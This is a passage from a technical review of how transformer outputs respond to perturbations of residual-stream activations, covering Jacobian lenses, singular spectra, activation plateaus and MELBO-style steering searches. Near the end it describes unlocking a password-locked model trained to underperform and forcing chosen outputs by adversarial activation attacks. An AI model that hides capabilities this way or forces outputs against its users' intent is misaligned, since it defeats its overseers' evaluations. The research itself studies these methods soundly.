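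The researchers also deleted the activation's components along the ten most active lens vectors at each token position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. When they did this over the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero, while most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Deleting random directions is a weak control, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions contains almost none of the activation, so a perturbation of matched length is better. The researchers used such controls when they asked three Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness. Deleting the lens directions sharply reduced the experiential language in the responses, while the matched perturbations left it near its usual level. This is a narrow measure of the output, scored by another language model, so it doesn't establish how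 the directions compare on KL divergence.

The researchers also fed single unit vectors into the next feed-forward block and measured the length of its output. In the middle layers, the output for lens vectors was up to about ten times as long as for isotropic random directions. Sparse autoencoder decoder directions that aligned closely with the lens also produced long outputs, while the least aligned half stayed near the random level. These figures are only a rough guide to sensitivity in context, because the researchers fed in each vector without the rest of a real activation.

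### Replications on other models

An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small and medium failed. It compared the lens with the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, which is equivalent to replacing the averaged Jacobian with the identity matrix. It measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the full model predicted, over 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving the first 32 token positions out of the average improved its typical rank in the early layers from about 8,000 to about 400, but the logit lens's typical rank stayed at around 40 or better.

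This failure has little bearing on whether the Jacobian measures sensitivity, because the computed derivatives matched the effects of actual small perturbations to within one part in a million. The failure was in using the average of those derivatives to decode activations. The early layers are also a hard test, since the lens rarely picks out the next token in Claude's early layers either. However, the lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, a task much closer to its purpose.

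*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, had more success with Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. The multilingual experiments worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer's vector always worked better than swapping the intermediate's, possibly because the questions were too easy. The reviewer expects the averaged directions to be noisy, and the noise to harm interventions more than reading. The review also notes that 10 prompts give nearly as good a lens as 1,000, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the GPT-2 result. The evidence for the lens is strongest in large models, and its value in small ones remains doubtful.

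### High-gain and low-gain directions in Gemma-2-2B

The averaged Jacobian also has singular vectors, which, unlike the lens vectors, are not tied to tokens. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, computed them for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, using 1,000 prompts cut to 64 tokens. At layer 12 of 26, the singular values fall rapidly. They called the space spanned by the top 1,536 right singular vectors "live" and the remaining 768 directions "quiet". They chose this cutoff themselves, and also tried keeping 768, 1,152 and 1,792 directions.

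The most direct test of the split replaced each activation with its projection onto the high-gain subspace and ran the remaining layers. On a scale where 0% is the model's loss with the activation set to zero and 100% is its normal loss, the projection recovered 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. The third of the dimensions that the projection removed therefore made a fairly small but nonzero contribution. For example, if zeroing the activation raised the loss from 3 to 11, recovering 95% would leave it at 3.4, a substantial drop in performance for a language model.

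Deleting the low-gain part could have little effect because the output is insensitive to those directions or because real activations barely extend along them. Deleting 768 random directions, or a component of the same length from the high-gain part, would help distinguish these explanations.

Most of the evaluation instead used probes, classifiers trained to predict a property such as topic or language from an activation. Each probe could use 1 to 32 coordinates. On the 36 tasks of SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, probes were more accurate on the projected activations than on the originals, at both layers and for every choice of boundary. On a second benchmark of 113 datasets, the projection made little difference at layer 12 and helped slightly at layer 20.

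Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders of their own design on the full activations and on the high-gain part. Probes on the two sets of latents performed about equally well in most settings. The clearest exception was SAEBench at layer 12 with 80 active latents, where the high-gain version was consistently better. So most of the benefit of discarding the low-gain directions disappeared when the probes used a learned dictionary.

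Probing accuracy is only indirect evidence about sensitivity. It measures what a classifier can read from an activation, and later layers may ignore that information. Conversely, the output may be very sensitive to a direction that has nothing to do with any of the 36 tasks. The improvement also depends on limiting the number of coordinates. If P is the projection and w is the weight vector of a linear probe, then

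$$w\cdot(Px) = (Pw)\cdot x$$

so a probe with access to every coordinate of the original activation x could compute the same score. The projection creates no new linear classifier. It only makes the relevant information easier to find in a few coordinates, and that is a fact about how the activations are laid out.

A direction may also have low gain in the averaged Jacobian because its effects cancel out in the averaging. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues caution that low-gain directions may matter in specific contexts or at intermediate layers.

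### Full spectra in larger models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured the Jacobian of each transformer block separately. They used 1,000 Wikipedia passages and three models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Multiplying the blocks' Jacobians together gives the first-order map from a chosen layer to the final residual stream. They summarized its singular values by their effective rank:

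$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

If seven singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank r is 7. The largest share, p₁, is always at least 1/r, so in n dimensions the top direction's effect, σ₁, is at least √(n/r) times the root-mean-square effect of an isotropic random direction. The last column of the table gives this lower bound for the measurements.

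| Model | Dimensions | Effective rank, first layer to last | Top direction against a random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 6.7 | at least 25 times |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4,096 | 42 | at least 10 times |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | 5.9 | at least 21 times |

A perfectly even spectrum would give a ratio of 1, so these ratios are informative, unlike a gradient's built-in advantage over a random direction. For Llama and OLMo, the calculation kept only the top 512 singular values, so their ratios are accurate only if the rest are negligible.

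Training produces much of the concentration. With its initial random weights, OLMo had an effective rank of about 326, roughly eight times the trained value. The true difference may be larger, because the calculation kept only 512 singular values and so capped the effective rank at 512.

The effective rank also depends on the starting layer. In Llama, it is about 436 for the last block alone and falls to 6.7 for the whole network, with the steepest drop in the early layers. This is consistent with the lens vectors in Claude, which spread out with depth. A direction 20 times as sensitive as a random one could therefore be ordinary at an early layer but exceptional at a late one.

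The concentration does not come simply from each block passing its strongest output directions to the next. In Llama, the leading output directions of one block overlap with the leading input directions of the next no more than chance would predict. Fernando and Guitchounts trace it instead to non-normality, which lets a matrix stretch some vectors far more than its eigenvalues would suggest. For example, the matrix

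$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. Removing this component from every block's averaged Jacobian, while keeping the eigenvalues, raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45. Replacing it with random matrices of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216, so the concentration depends on the particular structure that training produced.

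The main weakness of these measurements is that Fernando and Guitchounts ran each block in isolation on a single token. Attention gives a lone token all the weight regardless of the perturbation, so the Jacobians omit changes in attention, information from earlier tokens and effects on later ones. The spectra for ordinary text could therefore look quite different. The Jacobians also stop at the final residual stream, before the last normalization, so some of the largest singular values may belong to directions that barely change the prediction.

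Even when the effective rank is low, the other directions can still affect the output. A matrix with singular values of 1,000 and 10 has an effective rank of almost exactly 1, but it magnifies a perturbation along its weaker direction tenfold.

### A Jacobian with frozen terms

Golden (2025) found even lower-dimensional spectra in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. Golden froze some of the network's nonlinear terms (the normalization scale factors, feed-forward gates and attention weights) at their values for a given prompt, then differentiated what remained to get a "detached" Jacobian. Unlike an ordinary Jacobian, it reproduces the model's output embedding when multiplied by the input embeddings, with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶.

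The difference is easiest to see in Swish, an activation function that multiplies its input by a gate:

$$f(x) = x\,s(x), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

At x = 2 the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the gate gives a slope of 0.881, and multiplying that by 2 reproduces the output exactly. But the gate also changes when x does, so the true slope is

$$f'(x) = s(x) + x\,s(x)\,(1-s(x))$$

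which is 1.091 at x = 2. Raising x to 2.1 increases the output by 0.109, as the ordinary derivative predicts, while the frozen version predicts 0.088. The frozen slope can even have the wrong sign. At x = −3 it is 0.047, and the true slope is −0.088.

Freezing the scale factor in RMSNorm causes a similar disagreement. The ordinary Jacobian is zero along the direction of the activation. With the scale factor frozen, the Jacobian is a multiple of the identity. Multiplying the activation by this matrix gives the correct normalized activation, but the matrix wrongly implies that lengthening the activation will lengthen the output.

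The frozen Jacobian shows how the input adds up to this particular output, given the gates and attention weights that the prompt produced. Golden says that this reconstruction holds only at the original input and not in its neighborhood. The ordinary Jacobian is needed to measure sensitivity, which is how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

The singular vectors can still provide information about the computation. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of the leading output-side vectors correspond to words about bridges and local geography. The two methods give similarly low-dimensional results, which Fernando and Guitchounts treat as evidence that transformers narrow their computation with depth, though they agree that frozen Jacobians cannot measure sensitivity. How much freezing matters may depend on which terms are frozen and for what purpose. For example,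 *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that freezing only the attention patterns does not change the qualitative results of its averaged lens.

### From a spectrum to meaningful directions

An early attempt to turn Jacobian singular vectors into features had little success with language models. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) rescaled activations to vary equally in every direction, stacked the Jacobians to the next layer from all data points instead of averaging them, and used the right singular vectors. In a small image classifier, the method isolated one direction that separated animals from vehicles. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked token position, and the rest were no easier to interpret than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Superposition may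 explain the poor result, because the method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions.

A Jacobian's singular value spectrum shows how concentrated first-order sensitivity is, which provides a standard for judging any candidate direction. It cannot show whether the sensitive directions are meaningful. If R is any rotation of the residual stream, J and JR have the same singular values, but their right singular vectors can be entirely different. Interpreting the vectors requires separate evidence, such as which texts activate them or how perturbing the residual stream along them changes the model's behavior.

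A Jacobian's spectrum does not show which directions matter for larger perturbations. A direction whose effect on the output has zero slope at zero perturbation contributes nothing to the Jacobian, even if larger perturbations along it have a strong effect.

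## How the output responds as a perturbation grows

In trained language models, the output typically barely changes as a perturbation to a real activation starts to grow, then changes a great deal over a short distance. The initial flat region is called an activation plateau. Because the response is often not close to linear, its slope at zero may not predict the effect of a large perturbation.

*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a thesis proposal, defines plateaus formally. For a radius r in the output space, the plateau of an activation a is the connected set of activations, containing a, that the network maps to within r of its output for a. A larger r gives a larger plateau, so a plateau's size depends on the choice of r. Every continuous network has plateaus in this sense, even one with random weights. The experiments test for a more specific pattern, in which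 the response stays flat for a long way and then rises steeply.

### Real and random starting points

Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed GPT-2 small just before its second layer (layer 1 in the code). They used 10-token snippets of web text and changed only the activation at the last token. They started from either real activations or random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. They then moved each starting point in random directions and measured the KL divergence from the unperturbed output.

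The KL divergence barely changed around real activations until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, whereas it rose immediately around random starting points. A 40-degree rotation moves an activation by 2 sin 20° times its length, or about 68% of its length, so the plateaus around real activations are fairly wide.

KL divergence has zero slope at the start, so every KL curve starts flat. The result is still informative because the curves for random starting points also start flat but rise much sooner. Euclidean distance at a late layer, which doesn't have to start flat, showed the same difference.

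Heimersheim cautioned that the result might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces. A random vector with the right mean and covariance is still unlike a normal activation, and GPT-2's prediction from it could be unstable for many reasons. The post also compared perturbation directions, but that comparison depends heavily on the baseline.

### From one prompt to another

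Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, avoided random starting points by moving between two real activations. They took the activations A and B of two prompts, after the first layer and at the last token. They then ran the first prompt with A replaced by a point on the line between the two, and measured

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A+\alpha(B-A))\rVert_2$$

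Here F gives the residual stream after the last layer, and α runs from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve end at 1. A straight line then has a slope of 1 everywhere, while a curve with two plateaus and a jump between them has a much higher maximum slope.

The models were OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. The median curve across 1,000 pairs of unrelated excerpts from English books became steeper with model size in both families. It also became steeper during training. The OLMo curves were close to straight with random initial weights. The steepening leveled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the larger one.

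A little of the steepness arises because a straight line between two activations passes closer to the origin near its middle, where the same step turns the activation through a larger angle. For two perpendicular activations of equal length, this effect alone would give a maximum slope of about 1.3 after normalization. Some prompt pairs in the smallest Qwen2 model have maximum slopes above 10, so the effect explains very little of their steepness.

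Training could sharpen the median curve by creating more regions or by sharpening the borders of existing ones. Janiak and colleagues colored two-dimensional slices of activation space according to which of three real activations gave the most similar output. During training of the larger OLMo model, a smooth gradient of colors turned into solid blocks with increasingly sharp borders. In some slices, regions also appear to split, so both processes may be at work.

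They call these blocks stable regions and suggest that they follow differences in meaning. Their examples use the smallest Qwen2 model. Changing the last word of "The house at the end of the street was very" to "in" produced two plateaus and a jump, while changing "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" produced a nearly straight curve. But they hand-picked only three similar and three dissimilar pairs, and one of the "similar" pairs changed "of" to "in".

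In a broader analysis of the book excerpts, pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, even when the excerpts had nothing else in common, while pairs above 10 ended in different tokens. After only one layer, an activation probably still contains mostly information about its own token. A simpler explanation may therefore be that these regions reflect the last token more than the meaning of the passage.

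The nearly straight curves suggest that a derivative can be a good guide to the effect of movements within a region. They don't show that the output is sensitive between similar prompts, because dividing by d(1) removes the absolute size of the change, which may be tiny.

Stable regions are much larger than the regions in which a network is exactly linear. A network whose neurons switch abruptly between off and on is linear within each of many small cells of activation space, called polytopes. The gates in Qwen2 are smooth, so Janiak and colleagues counted changes in the gates' signs instead of polytope boundaries. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's typically crossed one stable-region boundary but flipped the signs of hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone. A stable region therefore contains many different local maps, all of which have a modest effect on the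 output.

They saw similar behavior in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models, so the exception may depend on the particular Gemma model or on the method.

### How the layers build a plateau

Follow-up experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, examined which parts of the network produce plateaus. The prompts differed only in their last token, as in "The house was big" and "The house was in". The experimenters rotated the activation at that token from one prompt's value to the other's and changed its length gradually, so it did not become unusually short in the middle. They then measured the relative distance

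$$D = \frac{\lVert y-y_A\rVert}{\lVert y-y_A\rVert+\lVert y-y_B\rVert}$$

where y is the output, or the activation at a later layer, and y_A and y_B are its values for the two original prompts. If y moved from y_A to y_B in a straight line at constant speed, D would rise steadily from 0 to 1. Some prompt pairs came close to this. Others showed two plateaus with a jump between them, and the experiments concentrated on those.

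The plateaus formed gradually, with each layer flattening the two ends of the curve a little more and steepening the middle. Starting the interpolation earlier in the network also sharpened the jump. With a fixed number of layers between the interpolation and the measurement, plateaus appeared at every depth, though early layers sharpened them somewhat more. Janiak and colleagues found something similar in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, where interpolating after layer 7 gave a smoother jump than after layer 1.

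To find out which blocks caused the plateaus, the experimenters froze the output of every attention block at its average over the whole interpolation. This changed the curves little. Freezing the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) in the same way eliminated the plateaus. The result could have been different, because the softmax inside an attention block can also saturate and produce flat stretches.

Normalization was not essential either. A version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves. But that model was originally trained with LayerNorm, so a model that never had it might behave differently. Normalization may still contribute in the ordinary model, because the residual stream vector gets shorter near the boundary, which makes LayerNorm more sensitive there.

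The experimenters then computed the Jacobian of each feed-forward block at every step of the interpolation and took its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. The norm peaked at the boundary, where the output also changed fastest. Because the norm combines all input directions, it does not measure how sensitive the block was to movement along the path. The number of neurons switching on or off per unit of distance also rose at the boundary, but only moderately.

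Small differences in slope can produce a sharp boundary because they multiply from layer to layer. As a simple model, let s be the position between the two prompts, from 0 to 1, and suppose that every layer changes it to

$$g(s) = s + 0.1\,s(1-s)(2s-1)$$

This keeps the two ends and the midpoint fixed and moves every other point slightly toward the nearer end. Its slope is 0.9 at the ends and 1.05 in the middle, so the curve for one layer looks almost straight. After 35 layers, the slope is 0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025 at the ends and 1.05³⁵ ≈ 5.5 in the middle. The middle is then about 220 times as sensitive as the ends, although the ratio in any single layer is at most 1.17. Real layers differ from one another and act on many directions at once, so their effects multiply less regularly, but the GPT-2 Large results fit this pattern.

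### Basins and barriers in newer models

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They rotated an activation x through a full circle, starting toward a perpendicular unit vector u, and tracked η(θ), the output of one or more layers at angle θ. The length of η's derivative is the speed at which the output changes with the angle. For random u, this speed was low around real activations and peaked at about 90 degrees on either side, where no component of x remains. They call the low-speed area a basin. In many of the experiments they removed all context except the beginning-of-text marker, because they too had found that the feed-forward layers are mainly responsible.

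Measuring the speed at the activation itself did not reveal the most distinctive property of real activations. Over a single layer, that speed was about the same for real activations and for synthetic ones with matching mean and covariance. The synthetic activations also lay in their own basins. This complicates the result from GPT-2 small, where the output began to change immediately around random starting points. However, that experiment measured the effect on the final prediction, while this one measured the effect of only one layer.

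Real and synthetic activations differed on circles that passed through two activations, measured over several layers. The speed rose to a barrier between two real activations, while two synthetic activations generally shared one basin with no barrier between them. Barrier height alone could distinguish the two kinds of pair. In a random draw of one pair of each kind, the real pair has the higher barrier 94% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic activation.

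The basins also help predict what a model will write. Finlayson and colleagues took the difference between Llama 3.1's average activations on English and Chinese Wikipedia and added it to activations from English text, which often makes the model continue in Chinese. They compared a fixed step length, tuned on 1,000 examples, with a separate length for each activation, chosen to move that activation to the point of lowest speed in the next basin. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the separate lengths raised the share of Chinese outputs from 74.8% to 77.9% and cut clearly non-Chinese outputs from 8.2% to 6.6%. The remaining outputs were punctuation and other neutral tokens.

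The gain is modest, but finding the low-speed points did not require checking the output's language. Choosing the best length for each activation by checking the output would have given 82.4% and 3.9%, so using the geometry achieved a good part of the possible improvement.

### Slope at the center, distance to the edge

The total change in the output can be no larger than the speed added up along the path:

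$$\lVert \eta(\theta)-\eta(0)\rVert \le \int_0^\theta \lVert \dot\eta(t)\rVert\,dt$$

The Jacobian J at the original activation gives the speed only at t = 0, where it equals ‖x‖‖Ju‖. When the path starts on a plateau, most of the change in output happens at much larger t, where the speed depends on Jacobians at other points.

How flat a plateau is at its center and how far it extends are separate properties, so ranking directions by one can reverse their ranking by the other. Suppose that the output moves from one state to another along a logistic curve,

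$$s(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-\theta_0)}}$$

where θ₀ is the angle at the middle of the jump and k is the steepness of the boundary.

| Direction | Middle of the jump, θ₀ | Steepness, k per degree | Slope at zero, per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40° | 0.1 | 0.0018 |
| B | 30° | 0.3 | 0.000037 |

Judged by the slope at zero, A is about 48 times as sensitive as B, yet B reaches the middle of its jump 10 degrees sooner. B's slope is smaller because its boundary is sharper, which makes the center of the plateau flatter. Since boundaries sharpen with training and model size, derivatives at the center may predict the edge's location less well in larger models, though none of the plateau experiments tested this.

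The distance to the plateau's edge also varies greatly between directions, and in some directions there is almost no plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for every direction but had to abandon it, because sensitivity measured by KL divergence differed by a factor of up to about 70. The least responsive directions never reached the threshold, and the most responsive ones crossed it at very small angles.

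A flat response to random perturbations fits the uneven Jacobian spectra of trained models. A random direction has only a small component along the few directions with the largest singular values, so the response can look flat even if the model is very sensitive to those few. A high singular value may then be a good sign that the plateau's edge is near in that direction. The plateau experiments did not rank the same directions by both singular value and distance to the edge, so it is unclear how often the two rankings disagree.

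### Whether plateaus require superposition

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus to test the theory that networks computing in superposition need error correction. Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theoretical work behind the prediction, objected in a comment that superposition is not needed to explain the results. Chan's argument starts from the premises that the network behaves correctly on ordinary text and that later layers read features as directions.

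Correct behavior should produce plateaus because many slightly different inputs call for the same answer. In Chan's example, a multiple-choice question follows different sets of worked examples. The activations differ slightly between sets, but a model that answers correctly must give nearly the same output for all of them. Nothing in training requires similar stability around activations that never occur. Most random directions are nearly perpendicular to any direction that a later layer reads, so a small random push hardly changes what that layer reads. Chan therefore saw the experiments as a check that the technique works rather than as support for a theory of superposition.

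Heimersheim agreed that the results could not show whether superposition was present, but replied that correct behavior is only a reason to expect plateaus and does not explain how the network produces them. One possible explanation was that the probabilities change but the preferred answer stays the same because it has a large lead. Heimersheim thought KL divergence would not plateau in that case. Another was that the activations change a good deal but the final normalization, unembedding or softmax hides the change. To test this, Heimersheim had perturbed the twelfth and last layer instead of the second, and the difference between the real and random cases disappeared. The final steps alone therefore do not produce that difference.

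Heimersheim favored the remaining explanation, that the intermediate layers shrink the perturbation when the activation is normal, and suggested that the mechanism might be as simple as neurons that do not respond until their input passes a threshold.

In the GPT-2 Large experiments, the plateaus formed gradually in the feed-forward blocks, which supports this part of the reply. It also strengthens Chan's objection, because thresholds in feed-forward blocks can flatten a response whether or not the features are in superposition. Near-perpendicular directions do not fully explain the plateaus. They would weaken a random push just as much around a random starting point, where GPT-2 small showed no plateau, so the difference must come from the layers' nonlinear response.

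Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim now acknowledge other explanations. Plateaus could be a general robustness that the model learns in training. Real activations might also lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and the layers might return slightly displaced activations to it. The network would then be correcting errors without treating any fixed set of feature directions specially. Plateaus alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because the output would hold steady around real activations under all of them.

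## Searching by optimization at a fixed perturbation size

An optimizer can detect effects beyond the edge of an activation plateau by first perturbing the activation, then computing the gradient at the perturbed point. It keeps the perturbation's length fixed and adjusts its direction in small steps to maximize the effect at that length.

### The MELBO objective

The best-known search of this kind is MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors". Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, proposed it as a way to discover what a model can do without naming the behavior in advance. It learns one vector θ, adds it to the residual stream at an early source layer, at every token position, and maximizes the resulting change at a later target layer:

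$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert=R}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{t\in I_i}\lVert Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\rVert^{p}\Big)^{1/q}$$

Here Z_{i,t}(θ) is the activation at the target layer for prompt i and token position t, and Z_{i,t}(0) is its value without the perturbation. I_i is the set of positions that count, usually all of them. The radius R is the fixed length of θ. Mack and Turner mostly used a single prompt.

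The exponent p controls how much the search favors large changes at a few positions. Suppose one vector moves two positions by 3 units each, while another moves one position by 4 and leaves the other alone. The first vector scores higher with the default of p = 2 (18 to 16), but the second scores higher with p = 4 (256 to 162). The exponent q, normally 1 or p, affects how the prompts combine. With a single prompt, q changes the size of the gradients but not which vector is best.

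The search can't start from θ = 0, because with p = 2 and q = 1 the objective has zero slope there. It starts from a random vector of length R and repeats these steps:

1. Run the model with θ added at the source layer, and compute the objective.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient of the objective with respect to θ.
3. Remove the part of the gradient that runs along θ, since it would only change the length.
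4. Move θ along what remains. Mack and Turner used AMSGrad, a variant of the common Adam optimizer, to set the size of the move.
5. Rescale θ to length R.

To find a second vector, the experimenter can keep it perpendicular to the first by removing any component along the first at every step. Mack and Turner found that this constraint helped produce varied vectors, especially in larger models.

This example works through one step in a toy network with a two-dimensional residual stream and one token position. The perturbation θ = (a, b) changes the target activation by (2a, b + b³). Let R = 2, p = 2 and q = 1, with a starting point of θ = (1.6, 1.2). The target activation changes by (3.2, 2.93), so the objective is 18.8. Its gradient is (12.8, 31.2), and removing the part along θ leaves (−10.3, 13.8). A gradient ascent step along this vector with a step size of 0.02 leads to (1.39, 1.48),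 which has length 2.03. Rescaling to length 2 gives (1.37, 1.45), where the objective has risen to 28.1.

Further steps lead to (0, 2), where the objective is 100. But about a quarter of random starts have b between −0.73 and 0.73, and those searches end at (2, 0) or (−2, 0), where the objective is only 16. Gradient ascent is only guaranteed to reach a point where no small turn increases the objective, so different starts can give different vectors. Mack and Turner rely on this, hoping that separate solutions correspond to separate behaviors.

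### What changes with the radius

For a very short perturbation, the change at position t is approximately J_tθ, where J_t is the Jacobian from the added vector to that position's target activation. With one prompt, p = 2 and q = 1, the objective becomes

$$\sum_t \lVert J_t\theta\rVert^2 = R^2\,v^\top\Big(\sum_t J_t^\top J_t\Big)v, \qquad \theta = Rv$$

This is the squared length of Jθ, where J stacks the separate Jacobians vertically. As R shrinks, the best direction tends to the top right singular vector of J if the top two singular values differ. Under the perpendicularity constraint, the next solution tends to the next right singular vector. With several prompts and q = 1, the sum of JᵀJ over prompts replaces JᵀJ, so effects of opposite sign don't cancel. When p = 4, the limit is generally not a singular vector, because the objective depends on the fourth powers of the changes.

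At larger radii the second derivatives start to matter. Writing Δ(Rv) for the change at the target and H(v, v) for its second derivative along v,

$$\lVert\Delta(Rv)\rVert^2 = R^2\lVert Jv\rVert^2 + R^3\,(Jv)\cdot H(v,v) + \dots$$

The new term changes sign when v does. A singular vector has no preferred sign, but a MELBO vector can. The number of solutions can change too, as it does in the toy network:

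| Radius | Change along (1, 0) | Change along (0, 1) | Where the search can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 | (1, 0) only |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.63 | Either; (1, 0) has the larger effect |
| 2 | 4.0 | 10.0 | Either; (0, 1) has the larger effect |

The Jacobian at the original activation is diag(2, 1) whatever the radius, so a linear search always ranks (1, 0) first.

For most of the prompts Mack and Turner tried, a range of intermediate radii gave fluent and varied continuations. They had expected that a smaller radius might do nothing and a larger one might produce only gibberish. Random vectors of the same length usually left the normal response unchanged or only rephrased it. This is what we would expect from activation plateaus, though the comparison is based on reading outputs, not on a measurement.

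It is less clear whether random vectors would work if they were longer. Mack's impression was that no length made them useful, but a comment in *altering discovered vectors that make meaningful but non-gibberish changes* discusses promising vectors from random search. It also reports that effective MELBO vectors are much shorter but sometimes have more erratic effects. If so, the optimization mainly reduces the length needed, so the output is more sensitive to the directions it finds, but they are not necessarily better for interpretation.

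The useful range of radii can be narrow. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a short student project, trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with the source layer a quarter of the way through the network and the target layer three quarters of the way. Another language model judged whether the output was comprehensible. Comprehensibility began to fall at a radius of about 0.55, and most outputs were nonsense above about 0.9. Between those radii, some vectors made the model answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese, and others made it respond to almost any prompt as a crisis helpline would.

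### Learning many directions at once

MELBO finds vectors one after another, and the perpendicularity constraint means that each depends on those before it. In December 2024 Mack introduced deep causal transcoding, which learns a whole set together. It averages the change at the target layer over token positions and prompts, then approximates this average change with a small one-hidden-layer network:

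$$\Delta(R\theta) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i\,\sigma(v_i\cdot\theta)\,u_i$$

In this formula θ has length 1. Each input direction vᵢ is a candidate sensitive direction at the source layer, uᵢ is the direction in which it moves the target, and αᵢ is the strength of the connection. The function σ can be linear, quadratic or exponential. "Deep" refers to the stretch of layers being approximated, typically about ten. Mack's reason for using so many layers is that the effects of unimportant directions tend to die out along the way.

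Fitting the linear version with perpendicular directions gives the singular vectors of the Jacobian. These vectors can't match features in superposition. The quadratic version fits the second derivatives, and the exponential version fits derivatives of every order. The radius determines how much weight the higher orders get.

To see why higher orders can help, take two features with directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. Suppose that each moves the target in its own perpendicular direction, by exp(vᵢ·θ) − 1, where θ now has its full length. Near zero both have the same slope, so the top singular vector lies exactly halfway between them. At larger radii the direction of greatest effect moves toward one feature or the other:

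| Radius | Angle from the best direction to the nearest feature |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 26.6° |
| 1 | 26.6° |
| 3 | 5.7° |
| 5 | 0.9° |

The separation occurs because the response accelerates as the perturbation grows, so putting the whole perturbation into one feature changes the output more than splitting it. If the response leveled off instead, a blend of features would change the output more at a large radius. Whether finite perturbations isolate features in a real model therefore depends on how its later layers respond.

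The algorithm for the exponential version resembles power iteration. Each round starts by making the input directions perpendicular. It then replaces each uᵢ with Δ(Rvᵢ), replaces each vᵢ with J(Rvᵢ)ᵀuᵢ, and rescales both to length 1. Here J(Rvᵢ) is the Jacobian at the perturbed activation. As R shrinks, J(Rvᵢ) approaches J, the Jacobian at the original activation, Δ(Rvᵢ) becomes proportional to Jvᵢ, and the procedure reduces to power iteration on several vectors. The final directions may not be perpendicular, because each round updates them after making them perpendicular.

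Mack chose the radius by pushing in random directions until the linear prediction differed from the true change by a preset amount. The same setting worked on several models with about 7 billion parameters. On a model of that size, learning 512 vectors from one prompt took about 30 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor.

In Mack's main comparison, the exponential version found vectors whose effects carried over to new prompts better than those of the linear and quadratic versions. Another experiment used a mathematics model that other researchers had trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it solved 3% of problems on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The best learned vector raised that to 23%, about a third of the performance that the password unlocked. The vector must have used computation that was already in the network. Because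 the 23% comes from the best of many candidates, it measures what the method can find rather than how a typical vector performs.

### Forcing a chosen output

Before researchers optimized activations to search for unknown behaviors, Fort (2023) optimized them for adversarial attacks in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. Adversarial attacks are perturbations that make a network give an output of the attacker's choice. Fort chose a random sequence of tokens as the target and perturbed the activations of the first few tokens in the context, just after the embedding layer, using the Adam optimizer for up to 300 steps to minimize the cross-entropy loss on the target. An attack succeeded if the model's most likely token matched the target at every position.

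Fort measured the longest target, t_max, that an attack could force half the time, and found

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}$$

The attacker controls *a* token positions and a fraction *f* of the coordinates at each, and the same perturbation must work on all *n* pairs of context and target. The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one fully controlled position can determine.

| Model | Dimensions of the residual stream | Output tokens per position, κ | Dimensions per output token |
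|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
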